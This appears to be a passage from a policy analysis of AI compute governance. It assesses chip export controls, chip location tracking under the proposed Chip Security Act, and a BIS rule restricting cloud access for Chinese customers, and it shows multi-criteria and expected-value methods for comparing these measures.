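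In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to these long deadlines and to the bill's request for "periodic" rather than random inspections. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sound. The Commerce Department could fix this problem by requiring random inspections in its detailed rules.

A change to the reporting duty is less visible but may matter more. The March version, which Rehman quotes, would have required companies to tell BIS whenever they could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Under Huizenga's later version, the department "may" include such a duty. Because a chip's failure to respond is the main sign that it has been smuggled, the most useful tracking information could stay with the exporter if reporting is not required.

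### Who accepts tracking?

Chip tracking has unusually broad support in Washington. According to Eastland, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, wants exported chips "tagged". Dorsey (2026) argues for the bill on behalf of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House called for exploring location verification. Lau and colleagues report that by November 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

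Chip tracking appeals to people who want fewer exports, because they see it as a way to catch smugglers, and to people who want more, because they can present it as an alternative to a ban. This agreement may not last once officials have to decide which chips a buyer can have.

Chipmakers have become less hostile to chip tracking, at least in public. But in October 2026, according to Infobae, Nvidia still called the diversion that authorities and journalists had uncovered "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing capacity. Epoch AI's much larger estimate of smuggling includes chips that nobody has found, so it isn't directly comparable with Nvidia's claim.

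Huizenga's bill would treat foreign buyers less favourably than American ones. An American company with a data centre in Malaysia could certify its own chips. A Malaysian company could do so only if the Commerce Department considered it reliable, and might otherwise have to accept inspectors or location checks. Some governments also restrict what data may leave their territory. The bill requires the department to explain how the rules would apply in those countries, but it doesn't settle which law would prevail.

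### The dispute over backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. Delay-based verification doesn't need one, because the chip only has to sign a number and never reveals the data it is processing. Jacobs explains that Fleet Intelligence can report on chips but can't switch them off or change how they behave. Customers can also inspect its code.

Supporters of the bill sometimes overstate what it does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the bill neither requires nor bans kill switches.

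A suspicious buyer may also ask what a future update could add. Nvidia's customers already depend on software that the company signs, and the US government could pressure Nvidia with or without a tracking law. Publishing the tracking program's code helps with only part of this problem, because it doesn't reveal what the rest of the chip's software does.

Beijing has questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Parameter's *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock* reports that Chinese officials stopped domestic technology companies from buying the company's hardware. This also helped Huawei, so it is weak evidence of how much Beijing fears American tracking.

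The US government may have given China more reason to be suspicious of chip tracking. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some AI servers, according to a Reuters report based on anonymous sources and summarised in heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers*. These trackers are not backdoors in Nvidia's chips, but a buyer who believes the report has less reason to trust an official promise that an openly declared tracking scheme only tracks location.

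### Reporting and disabling carry different risks

A location check that places a chip within several hundred kilometres reveals little about its owner. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily customers use their processors, how much data moves through memory and how well the connections between chips perform. A rival could use these records to work out when a company started a large training run. Regulators checking for smuggling need only the chip's identity, its rough location and the time of its last reply. A rule that limited reports to those items would prevent most of the privacy loss.

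Tracking software could also contain a flaw that lets attackers into the servers. The program in Fleet Intelligence only reads data, which limits what an intruder could do through its normal functions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy doubts that the benefits justify such risks, because location checks are easy to fake when they rely on a device's own report of its position or on the layout of the network. These criticisms apply less to delay-based checks, because the owner can add delay but can't remove it. Secure sites with no outside connection could choose inspections instead.

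The risk of lost sales depends on how many chipmakers use tracking. If only Nvidia required it, some customers could switch to AMD. A law covering all American chips would remove that option and leave mainly Chinese suppliers. Transformer reported in 2025 that Chinese suppliers were still far behind in quality and scale, so few large buyers outside China seem likely to leave over location checks alone.

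A power to disable chips would increase all these risks and could itself be abused. It would also make slow replies much more harmful. Suppose poor connections mean that 1% of a million lawful chips give only slow replies in one month. Under a reporting scheme, officials would have to ask about 10,000 chips, many of them probably in the same few buildings. If each chip needed a successful location check to renew its licence, all 10,000 could stop working.

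Disabling does have one clear advantage, because a smuggled chip that needed renewals would eventually stop working. That prospect would also lower the price buyers in China were willing to pay. A scheme could get part of this benefit at less risk by refusing renewal only after an inspector had confirmed that the chip was missing, but smuggled chips would then keep working for longer.

### What happens after a chip goes missing?

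Location reports affect China's computing power only if someone acts on them. American officials can't recover chips from a data centre in China, but they can stop the next delivery and punish companies outside China that helped supply them.

How much smuggling chip tracking prevents depends heavily on how quickly exporters act on the results. Suppose a front company orders 1,000 chips a month for ten months and sends them all to China. The smuggler gets only 1,000 chips if the exporter holds each order until it confirms that the previous chips are at the approved site, but 10,000 if the exporter records the results and keeps shipping. The smuggler could get around the hold by using ten companies that each order once, so tracking works better with careful checks on new customers.

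In the Megaspeed case, officials investigated for more than a year before they restricted exports to the company, which suggests that a lack of information is not always the problem. A location report might have started the investigation sooner or provided better evidence, but it could not have made the departments act faster.

Even a perfect response would have a limited effect on Chinese AI, since halving past smuggling would have delayed it by only a month or two. Tracking would also start mainly with new exports, because Huizenga's text covers chips exported or transferred after the rules take effect. A chip already in China, or one that stays with its current owner abroad, would not need a tracking mechanism.

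The same technology could be more valuable to a government that wants a verifiable treaty. A fast reply proves to whoever runs a landmark server that the chip is nearby, so rival states could each run their own servers. They would first have to agree on who controls the chips' keys. If the manufacturer kept copies, its government could use them to make chips appear to be where they weren't. Avellar sees export enforcement as a chance to test methods for such treaties, and Rehman would make the bill's optional register of chips and users compulsory partly for this reason.

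### Would tracking allow looser export rules?

Supporters of trade hope that the United States could sell chips more freely if it knew where they were. Huizenga's text would require the Commerce Department's report to Congress to include any recommendations for more flexible export rules for chips with tracking. It wouldn't require the department to recommend or adopt a change.

Chip tracking strengthens the case for allowing sales only where diversion is the reason for restricting them. BIS gave that reason for the licences now needed in Malaysia and four other countries, so tracking could make sales there safer. It doesn't support sales to China, because the objection is to Chinese companies using the chips, and a location check would only confirm that the chips were in China. Tracking also can't detect whether a Chinese company is renting a chip that has never left Johor, Malaysia.

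Even where the argument applies, looser rules could increase smuggling. Suppose licences limit sales to a country to 100,000 chips a year, and smugglers divert 5% of them, or 5,000. If sales rose to 300,000 without licences, tracking would have to cut the diverted share to about 1.7% to keep the number of smuggled chips from rising. No published evidence shows that it can. A government could test this by exempting tracked chips in one country from licensing for a year and sending inspectors to randomly chosen sites.

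BIS already accepts monthly reports in place of licences for American-owned recipients in the five countries. But it limits this to companies it can easily punish, which suggests it values its power over the buyer at least as much as the report. In the same month, the US government tightened the licensing rules and Nvidia expanded tracking, so buyers abroad have so far faced more monitoring without getting easier access to chips.

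## How do restrictions on cloud access fare on the four criteria?

Rented compute is in some ways easier to govern than chips that have been sold. The owner of the chips can cut off a customer's access by ending the service. It can also limit how much each customer uses, and it already tracks usage because it charges by the hour. But the customer doesn't import anything, so customs and licensing officials have no occasion to check who the customer is.

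The gap in the American rules on remote access dates from January 2009, when BIS decided that the rules didn't cover cloud computing. BIS confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When BIS restated its controls on Chinese companies abroad in May 2026, the guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The rule of 19 November 2026 goes further, because it can require a licence for the service itself.

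### Three designs

| Design | What the provider has to do | Easiest way around it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named customers | Refuse anyone on a government list | Set up a company that isn't on the list | Falls mostly on the listed companies |
| Licence above a compute threshold | Add up what covered customers rent, and get permission above the limit | Divide the rental between providers | Delays and lost customers |
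| Identity checks with reporting | Verify customers and their owners, and report suspicious ones | Hide the real owner | Paperwork and less privacy for lawful customers |

The first two designs depend partly on the third, identity checks, because a provider can't refuse a listed company or count Chinese customers without knowing who its customers are. Identity checks alone don't block anyone, but they give officials information to act on. The November rule combines a threshold with identity checks, and also lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular items or destinations.

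A simpler and harsher bill, introduced in Congress in July 2023, would have prohibited support for any remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau.

### What the November rule requires

The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Holland & Knight points out that even an independent company in Singapore can trigger the rule if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

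A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered customers access to more than 12 million TPP. Being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing. The limit applies to what those customers can use, so a very large data centre with a few small Chinese customers stays below it. BIS decides on applications case by case.

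Data centres that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole count as one, even if their only connection is digital. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by putting half of a customer's servers in another building on the same network.

Ownership checks cover more than the customer's address. The chip seller has to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a covered country. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller is presumed under the rule to know of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

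**Chips already in place** can come under the rule when their use changes. If a data centre starts to serve covered customers above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original import. Data centres that were already doing so before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by then isn't enough.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. The chips must be used for nothing else, and the seller must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify.

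American operators abroad get no exemption, although they do under the five-country licences that the same rule introduced. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, according to National Law Review, because chips installed there have never been exported.

### A data centre at the threshold

Suppose a Malaysian operator has 5,000 H100s in servers of eight, and a Chinese company rents 94 of the servers. Each chip has a TPP of 15,832:

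94 × 8 × 15,832 = 11,905,664

This is just below the limit. If the customer adds one server, the total rises to 12,032,320 and the operator needs a licence. The same could happen if a second Chinese company rented the extra server. WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, but BIS's introduction also refers to computing power for "an entity", so operators will want BIS to clarify whether different companies' access is added together.

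Staying below 12 million TPP may not be enough to avoid export controls. BIS says that a 2023 control already applies to chips exported for a data centre if a covered company remotely uses more than half of the centre's total compute.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented by Chinese company | TPP rented | Above 12 million? | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 752 | 11.9 million | No | No |
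| 5,000 | 760 | 12.0 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |

With newer chips, the customer reaches the limit sooner. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s exceed it, compared with 758 H100s.

The limit also doesn't depend on how long the customer rents the chips. At full 16-bit speed, 752 H100s would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would take about 13 months. A customer could train a fairly large model this way without anyone needing a licence, but a provider would need one to rent 760 chips to a customer for a single day.

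### The KYC scheme of 2023 and its successors

A limit on total operations would avoid that problem. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose one for American cloud companies, modelled on the checks that banks make. A provider can calculate the total from its bills. A million H100-hours, for example, amount to at most about 3.6 × 10^24 operations at 16-bit speed. The scheme works in four steps:

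1. The provider tracks each customer's total and starts the checks before it reaches the threshold.
2. It identifies the company, its directors and its real owners, and compares their details with government registers.
3. It asks what the compute is for and watches for use that doesn't fit the answer.
4. It keeps records and reports customers that match a high-risk profile, such as one with unexplained funding or strong ties to a country of concern.

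Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, a level only a handful of models had reached. They proposed banning sales above the threshold only to companies on the Entity List and opposed a wider ban on Chinese customers.

The US government adopted part of the idea in its executive order of October 2023, which imposed identity checks on American cloud providers' foreign customers and was in force until January 2025. Ansari regards the order as evidence that such duties are workable, but notes that nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be when customers wanted to deceive.

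The checks have since returned as conditions on chip exports, in the H200 terms published in the Federal Register and in the November rule. This arrangement is weaker than the one Egan and Heim had in mind, because the seller must be able to give BIS the information but rentals below the threshold don't go into any central record.

Such duties also need enforcement, as the banking example shows. From 1972 until 1985, American banks largely ignored a reporting law. After the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply and customers became more evasive. The 2024 federal budget allotted $229 million to the US agency that runs the banking checks, about as much as BIS had for all its work in 2026. BIS's overstretched staff will also have to process the applications from existing data centres by mid-February.

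### Can a provider tell what its chips are doing?

A provider can apply the 12 million TPP limit without knowing whether a customer is training a model. To apply the exception for recommender systems, however, the provider would need to know how the customer uses the chips, because a customer could use exempt chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

Supporters of monitoring often cite an accuracy of 95%. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) attributes this figure to a 2022 study by Weiss and colleagues, whose classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs. Ansari presents the same figure as the accuracy of identifying AI training, which is a somewhat different task. The signals available for distinguishing workloads include power use, network traffic and how busy the processors are.

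*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that such results may not carry over to the largest models in commercial data centres. Even if they did, most alarms could be false. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are large training runs, and the classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. It would find 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so 84% of its alarms would be false. Checking only the biggest customers would lower that share, since large training runs are more common among them.

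Training runs are harder to identify when customers want to hide them. Training repeatedly processes some data and then updates the model, which creates a regular pattern in the hardware's activity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) examines four ways to disturb this pattern. An operator can split each update into smaller pieces, slow the chips down, or mix in work that looks like answering users. The fourth method also mixes in such work, but during training with LoRA, a technique that adjusts only a small part of a model.

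The study started with a detector trained on 930 ordinary recordings, none of which included an attempt at evasion. It then added recordings of three of the four evasion methods to the training data and tested the detector on the fourth. This is a much fairer test than using methods already in the training data, because a real evader would look for a new one. The study also set the alarm so that it never flagged genuine non-training work as training. A provider would want that setting to avoid accusing lawful customers, but it makes disguised training easier to miss.

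*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that training takes energy whatever the software looks like. A customer that runs its chips at half speed to avoid detection has to rent them for twice as long, so even an imperfect classifier can make evasion expensive.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed resistance to cheating and protection of customers' privacy as unsolved, and Ansari still found no systematic test of evasion in April 2026. The studies from June and September have begun that testing. For now, classification is feasible for sorting customers who aren't trying to evade it, and the 95% figure should be applied only to them.

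### Split rentals and hidden owners

A customer can get around a threshold more simply by using several providers. If a Chinese company rents 750 H100s from each of three unrelated data centres, each provides about 11.9 million TPP and none needs a licence. The company might then connect the three sites for one training run. They could arguably then count as linked data centres, but the providers may not know about each other.

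Customers could avoid a reporting threshold by splitting their rentals among cloud providers. Some bank customers did the equivalent when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, dividing their money into smaller deposits. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime. Cloud providers could detect split rentals by comparing their customer records, but Egan and Heim note that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. A government office could collect the records instead. It would still depend on each provider to identify its own customers' training runs, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* explains, so errors in identifying those runs would also weaken the search for split rentals.

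Hidden ownership is harder to deal with. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 40% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the firm that wants to rent. The investor's indirect share is 20%, below the 25% at which US rules on company ownership automatically treat someone as an owner, though a person with substantial control counts at any share. The November rule covers any direct or indirect ownership or control, so an honest answer from the firm would reveal the investor. The provider would have to judge whether the investor's influence makes the firm Chinese. If the investor had put the shares in a friend's name, the documents might show nothing unusual.

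Restrictions on cloud access are highly feasible against well-known companies that rent openly, but much less feasible against customers willing to use front companies. The Megaspeed affair suggests that some customers are willing to do this.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS can clearly attach conditions when it approves a chip for export. It is less clear that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, also lets it regulate a service that a foreign company provides with a chip it already owns.

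The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by extending the 2018 law to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If it has still not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

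BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. Anyone who challenges the rule in court can cite that support as evidence that BIS lacked the power already. BIS can reply that the rule controls chips based on their use, a familiar kind of export control, and that a change of use counts as a new transfer.

That reply is strongest for new shipments. It is weaker for old chips put to a new use, and weakest for the 90-day requirement, since WilmerHale found that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition those licences would give relief from. A court could strike down one part and leave the others, in which case new chips would be controlled but those installed earlier would remain available to Chinese customers.

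BIS's claim about the 2023 control is also open to dispute. BIS now considers that earlier chip shipments may have broken the law if the data centre's main user was Chinese, and it advises the companies responsible to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable". Companies that relied on the earlier advice may hesitate to report themselves, leaving BIS with less information about how the trade works.

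### Who accepts the restrictions?

Large American cloud companies have shown some willingness to check their customers. Microsoft proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI compute in 2023, when the likely threshold would have affected very few of its customers. Its support may not extend to a licence requirement that begins at 758 H100s.

BIS will take comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and these should make clearer which parts the providers would resist. SIA (2025) objected to the AI Diffusion Rule partly because the government had written it without formally consulting the industry, and companies could make the same complaint now.

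Cloud providers in Southeast Asia that built data centres to serve Chinese customers have the most to lose. They invested when the US government said its rules did not cover such services. Complying could eliminate their main source of income, so their cooperation will depend largely on whether they need more American chips.

The rule raises a question of sovereignty for host governments, because the US government is deciding whom a local company may serve with equipment it has already paid for. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use would help enforcement, but it doesn't cover their customers' identities. A host government could require data centres to disclose those too, or it could restrict the transfer of customer records to an American chip seller.

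### Privacy, costs and lost business

Identity checks collect sensitive information, such as the owners' home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers, which are all on the list Egan and Heim suggest. The November rule adds a commercial risk, since a data centre may have to reveal details about its customers to the company that sells it chips. The seller could use those details to approach the customers directly. The data centre could reduce this risk by having an independent auditor confirm the checks, if BIS accepted that as sufficient.

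Monitoring what customers do would intrude further. Egan and Heim would rely on billing records and the type of cluster ordered, which providers already have, without inspecting the customer's code or data. Some providers offer confidential computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. A rule requiring providers to inspect that data would remove this protection for hospitals and banks as well as for suspected evaders.

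Financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with rules against financial crime in the United States in 2022. Compute checks should cost far less because fewer companies rent thousands of chips, but they would cost small providers more per chip. A compliance team that costs $1 million a year adds $1,000 per chip a year for a provider with 1,000 chips and $10 for one with 100,000. Small providers may refuse every customer with a Chinese connection, including lawful ones. Their customers would tend to move to the largest cloud companies.

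Some Chinese customers will move to suppliers that use no American technology. Egan and Heim feared that a complete ban would reduce the American share of the cloud market and make China concentrate on its own chips. The threshold limits this loss by exempting small rentals. Chinese chipmakers can't yet supply enough chips to replace large rentals, but the risk of losing those customers grows as Chinese output increases.

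### How much computing power is at stake?

Chip imports into Malaysia and its neighbours indicate that the rental trade is large, but they are not a measure of its size, because some of those chips serve local or American customers and smugglers have sent others on to China. A proper estimate would need contracts or customer records.

The delay formula can at least show how large the rental trade would have to be to matter. The table uses invented rental figures and assumes that China has 1.9 million H100-equivalents of its own, that rented chips add to this total, and that the rule ends all rentals and China does not replace them.

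| Rented H100-equivalents lost | Share of China's total | Delay if the compute requirement falls 3× a year | Delay if it falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 300,000 | 14% | 1.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 1,000,000 | 34% | 4.6 months | 2.2 months |

Restrictions can affect individual companies much more than the country as a whole. A developer with 10,000 H100s in China and 40,000 rented abroad would lose four-fifths of its compute. This would delay it by about 18 months at the threefold rate and eight months at the tenfold rate, unless it could rent from someone else in China.

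The real effect will be smaller than these figures because customers can keep rentals below the threshold or move them to data centres in the United States. BIS may also grant many of the licences. If it approved nearly all of them, the rule would work mainly as a register of large Chinese customers. That would still be useful because the applications due by February could give the government a first official count of the trade.

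The rule does less for other goals. A criminal who needs a few dozen chips would use far less compute than the limit, and the rule doesn't help identify dangerous customers from countries it doesn't cover. A scheme that applied to all large customers, as Egan and Heim proposed, would be more useful to a domestic regulator. It could also help to verify a treaty, because providers' records would show who had enough compute for a large training run.

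### Does renting preserve leverage or defeat the controls?

Egan and Heim argue that it's better to have a Chinese company rent American chips than own them. The provider can see how much the company uses and can end the service if relations worsen or the company turns out to work for the army. Renting, like selling, keeps customers dependent on American technology.

The opposing argument is that an H100 rented abroad runs as fast as one in Beijing, so a ban on buying chips does little more than change where the data centre is located.

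The effect of ending cloud service depends largely on what the customer uses the chips for. At full speed, 10,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months. If the US government ends the service in the fifth month, the developer still has the finished model and can run it elsewhere. Ending the service in the third month would interrupt training, but developers regularly save copies of a model during training and could resume from the latest one if they found other chips. The threat of ending service is therefore serious only while other chips are scarce.

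The leverage is greater over a company that uses rented chips to serve its customers, because losing access to them would interrupt its service immediately. As AI companies devote more of their compute to running models, this dependence should grow. But a company that expects to be cut off will keep some chips at home or pay for Chinese ones, and each use of the threat makes other companies more likely to do the same.

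Leverage also requires someone who can end the service. An American cloud company has to obey a lawful American order to do so, but a Malaysian operator might refuse. The US government could then stop future chip deliveries but couldn't switch off the chips the operator already has. The case for renting is therefore much stronger for American-owned data centres than for the independent ones in Southeast Asia that prompted the rule.

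Both arguments can be right because they compare renting with different alternatives. Renting China the 880,000 chips approved for sale by May 2026 would give the United States more control than selling them, since it couldn't take the chips back after a sale. But renting also gives Chinese developers computing power they would lack if they could neither buy nor rent the chips. People who expect a strict, well-enforced sales ban therefore have more reason to worry about rentals than those who expect large sales or smuggling to continue.

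The November rule takes a middle position by allowing small rentals and requiring review of large ones. BIS could keep some leverage by granting short licences for running models and refusing them for large training runs, but it would then have to classify workloads, and nobody has shown that this can be done reliably when customers try to evade it. Because the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, some Chinese customers may move to them. That would make the rule less effective at denying access, but those customers would be using chips in the place where American officials can most easily find out who is using them and order the provider to stop.

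## How should the criteria be weighed against each other?

The table compares the three kinds of measure for a single goal, denying computing power to China. The confidence level in brackets reflects how much evidence supports each judgement and how soon that evidence could go out of date.

| | Export controls | Chip tracking | Cloud access restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Strong against open sales, moderate against smuggling (high) | Ready for cooperative cloud companies, unproven against states (medium) | Strong against well-known customers, weak against front companies (medium) |
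| Social acceptability | In force, but contested and often reversed (high) | Broad support in Washington, distrust among some foreign buyers (medium) | Some support from large American providers, probable resistance in Southeast Asia (low) |
| Downside risk | Lost sales and retaliation now (medium), perhaps stronger Chinese chipmakers later (low) | Small for location reports (medium), possibly severe for a power to disable chips (low) | Compliance costs, less privacy and lost customers (medium) |
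| Expected impact | Large on how much AI China can run (medium), months of delay for its best model (low) | Small alone, larger if officials act on the reports (medium) | Large for some Chinese developers, unknown for China as a whole (low) |

None of these measures is worse than another on all four criteria. If one were, an assessor could drop it without deciding which criteria matter most. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British officials, calls this eliminating an option by dominance. Because no measure can be dropped this way, the assessor needs a way to combine the criteria.

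### Minimum standards, weighted scores and expected value

**Minimum standards** rule out any option that falls short on a criterion, however good it is otherwise. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's manual on appraising policy, has officials rate options red, amber or green and discard any with a red rating before comparing the rest. For a chip measure, the standards might be that it can start within two years and that evading it costs more than a smuggler would earn.

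Minimum standards are useful for feasibility and severe harm, where other merits can't make up for failure. They work less well for acceptability, which can change within a year, as it did for compulsory chip tracking. If a mechanism fails a standard, that is no reason to stop researching it. Ansari recommends that governments fund work on immature mechanisms but not pass laws that assume the mechanisms already exist.

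**Weighted scores** turn each judgement into a number, usually from 0 to 100, and add the numbers up:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The weights add up to 1, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable when people would accept the exchange, such as a little more paperwork for a little more security, but not when the low score means that the measure doesn't work.

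Suppose someone proposes a chip that recognises military work and refuses to do it. Exporters, buyers and allies would all like the idea, but nobody knows how to build the chip. These invented scores compare it with an ordinary export licence, giving each criterion the same weight:

| Option | Feasibility | Acceptability | Low risk of harm | Impact if it works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
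| Chip that refuses military work | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 67.5 |
| Export licence | 70 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 58.75 |

The impossible chip wins by almost nine points because it gets full credit for being popular, harmless and effective in theory.

The Government Analysis Function explains that adding scores is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on a third. One warning sign is that people answer "it depends" when asked how much of one criterion they would give up for another. The value of a chip measure's larger impact depends on whether the measure works at all, so impact should be multiplied by feasibility, not added to it. Setting a minimum feasibility standard before adding the scores also removes the worst cases.

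People also often choose weights badly. Almost anyone would give national security a heavy weight if asked how important it is, even if the options hardly differ in their effect on it. Both British guides therefore recommend swing weighting, in which people judge how much the difference between the worst and best options matters on each criterion. If one tracking scheme delayed Chinese developers by two weeks and another by three, the swing would be one week, and a large difference in privacy could reasonably outweigh it.

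Both guides allow officials to use this method only to narrow a long list of public spending options, even when the weights are chosen carefully. Officials must then use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis to choose from the shortlist.

**Expected value** uses probabilities and amounts instead of scores. An unworkable measure therefore gets no credit for the benefit it would bring if it worked, but the probabilities and amounts are often little more than guesses.

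### An example with adoption included

A simple version of expected value covers all four criteria:

value = chance of adoption × (chance of working × benefit − harm)

The following numbers are invented. Option A could be a strict, compulsory measure and option B a milder one. Benefit and harm are measured in the same unit.

| Option | Chance of adoption | Chance of working | Benefit | Harm | Value |
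|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 2.08 |
| A, with better political prospects | 0.6 | 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 3.0 |

B starts slightly ahead because it is twice as likely to be adopted. If A's chance of adoption rises to 0.6, A is clearly ahead.

The right calculation also depends on who is making the choice. A minister who can adopt either measure should ignore the chance of adoption and compare A's value of 5 with B's 2.6. Campaigners should compare how much their work would raise each measure's expected value. If a year of campaigning would raise A's chance of adoption from 0.4 to 0.5 or B's from 0.8 to 0.85, it would add 0.5 to A's expected value or 0.13 to B's. They should therefore work on A, even though B's expected value is higher before the campaign.

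The formula makes several assumptions:

- **The measure works completely or not at all.** Most chip measures work partly, stopping careless smugglers but not careful ones.
- The harm occurs in full whenever governments adopt the measure. That is roughly true of compliance costs but not of a leak or an abuse of power, which may never happen.
- **Only the average matters.** People who would pay extra to avoid a gamble need what the Government Analysis Function calls expected utility, which is based on questions about the risks they would accept.
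- A rejected measure has a value of zero.

The last assumption is harmless only if benefit and harm are measured against what would happen anyway. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the current British manual, stresses that business as usual does not mean doing nothing, because companies and public bodies continue to pursue their own aims. Nvidia, for example, plans to require tracking software from some foreign cloud companies whether or not Congress passes a law. Crediting the Chip Security Act with tracking those companies' chips would count what the manual calls deadweight, an outcome that would have happened without the measure.

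### Testing whether a ranking holds

Since most of the inputs are uncertain, an assessor should change them one at a time and see whether the ranking changes. Here B stays at 2.08 and each of A's inputs varies over a plausible range:

| Input for option A | Range | A's value | A beats B if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.0 to 3.0 | above 0.416 |
| Chance of working | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 2.4 | above 0.82 |
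| Benefit | 5 to 15 | 0.4 to 3.6 | above 10.25 |
| Harm | 6 to 1 | 0.8 to 2.8 | below 2.8 |

Every threshold in the last column is very close to the original estimate. Nobody can tell a 40% chance of adoption from a 42% chance, so the two options are effectively tied. The benefit affects A's value most, so it is the most useful input to study further, if more research could narrow its range.

Inputs can also change together. Sponsors often win votes by weakening a bill, as the MATCH Act's sponsors did when they let firms continue servicing some chipmaking machines in China. Suppose a similar concession raised A's chance of adoption to 0.6 but reduced its benefit from 10 to 7. Its value would fall from 2.0 to 0.6 × (0.8 × 7 − 3), or 1.56. A test that changed only the chance of adoption would wrongly show the value rising to 3.0.

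Weights need testing too. In an example from *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, the leading option beats the runner-up by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others to compensate, puts the runner-up ahead by 83 to 82.5. But this calculation gives the runner-up 80 points on one of the criteria, while an earlier table in the guide gives it only 40. With 40 points, it would lose under both sets of weights, so that one score matters more here than the change in weights.

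The inputs to vary for the real measures are the low-confidence entries in the comparison table. For export controls, these are the growth of Chinese chip production and the length of the delay. For cloud restrictions, the main unknown is how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How the goal changes the ranking

Ansari matches the 20 hardware mechanisms to four settings in which governments or companies might use them.

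| Setting | Best-matched mechanisms | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud records, customer checks, workload classification, attestation, compute licences | Can't reach chips abroad, and many don't cover chips that developers own themselves |
| Deal between two states | Location tracking, remote attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment | The two sides don't fully trust each other |
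| Treaty with an inspection body | Inspections, chip registries, on-chip metering, proof of training, off-switches, equipment controls | Several of the mechanisms still require research |
| Industry self-regulation | Cloud records, refusal of customers, attestation, internal compute limits | Companies can't do much that needs new hardware or joint action |

Checks by cloud providers are among the best options for a domestic regulator, which has legal power over the providers. They rank much lower for a treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat could use its own data centres. Inspections and registries rank higher for a treaty than for a domestic regulator because they can cover those data centres too.

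The matching doesn't consider which groups would support or oppose each mechanism. The category of bilateral deals is also too broad. Ansari treats the American controls on China as a one-sided version of such a deal, but denying chips to a rival is a different goal from reaching an agreement with it. A location check could serve either goal, but an export ban serves only denial.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts with the agreements states might want and assesses which ones they could verify.

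| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips with another state | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

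The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions. For example, it assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military work.

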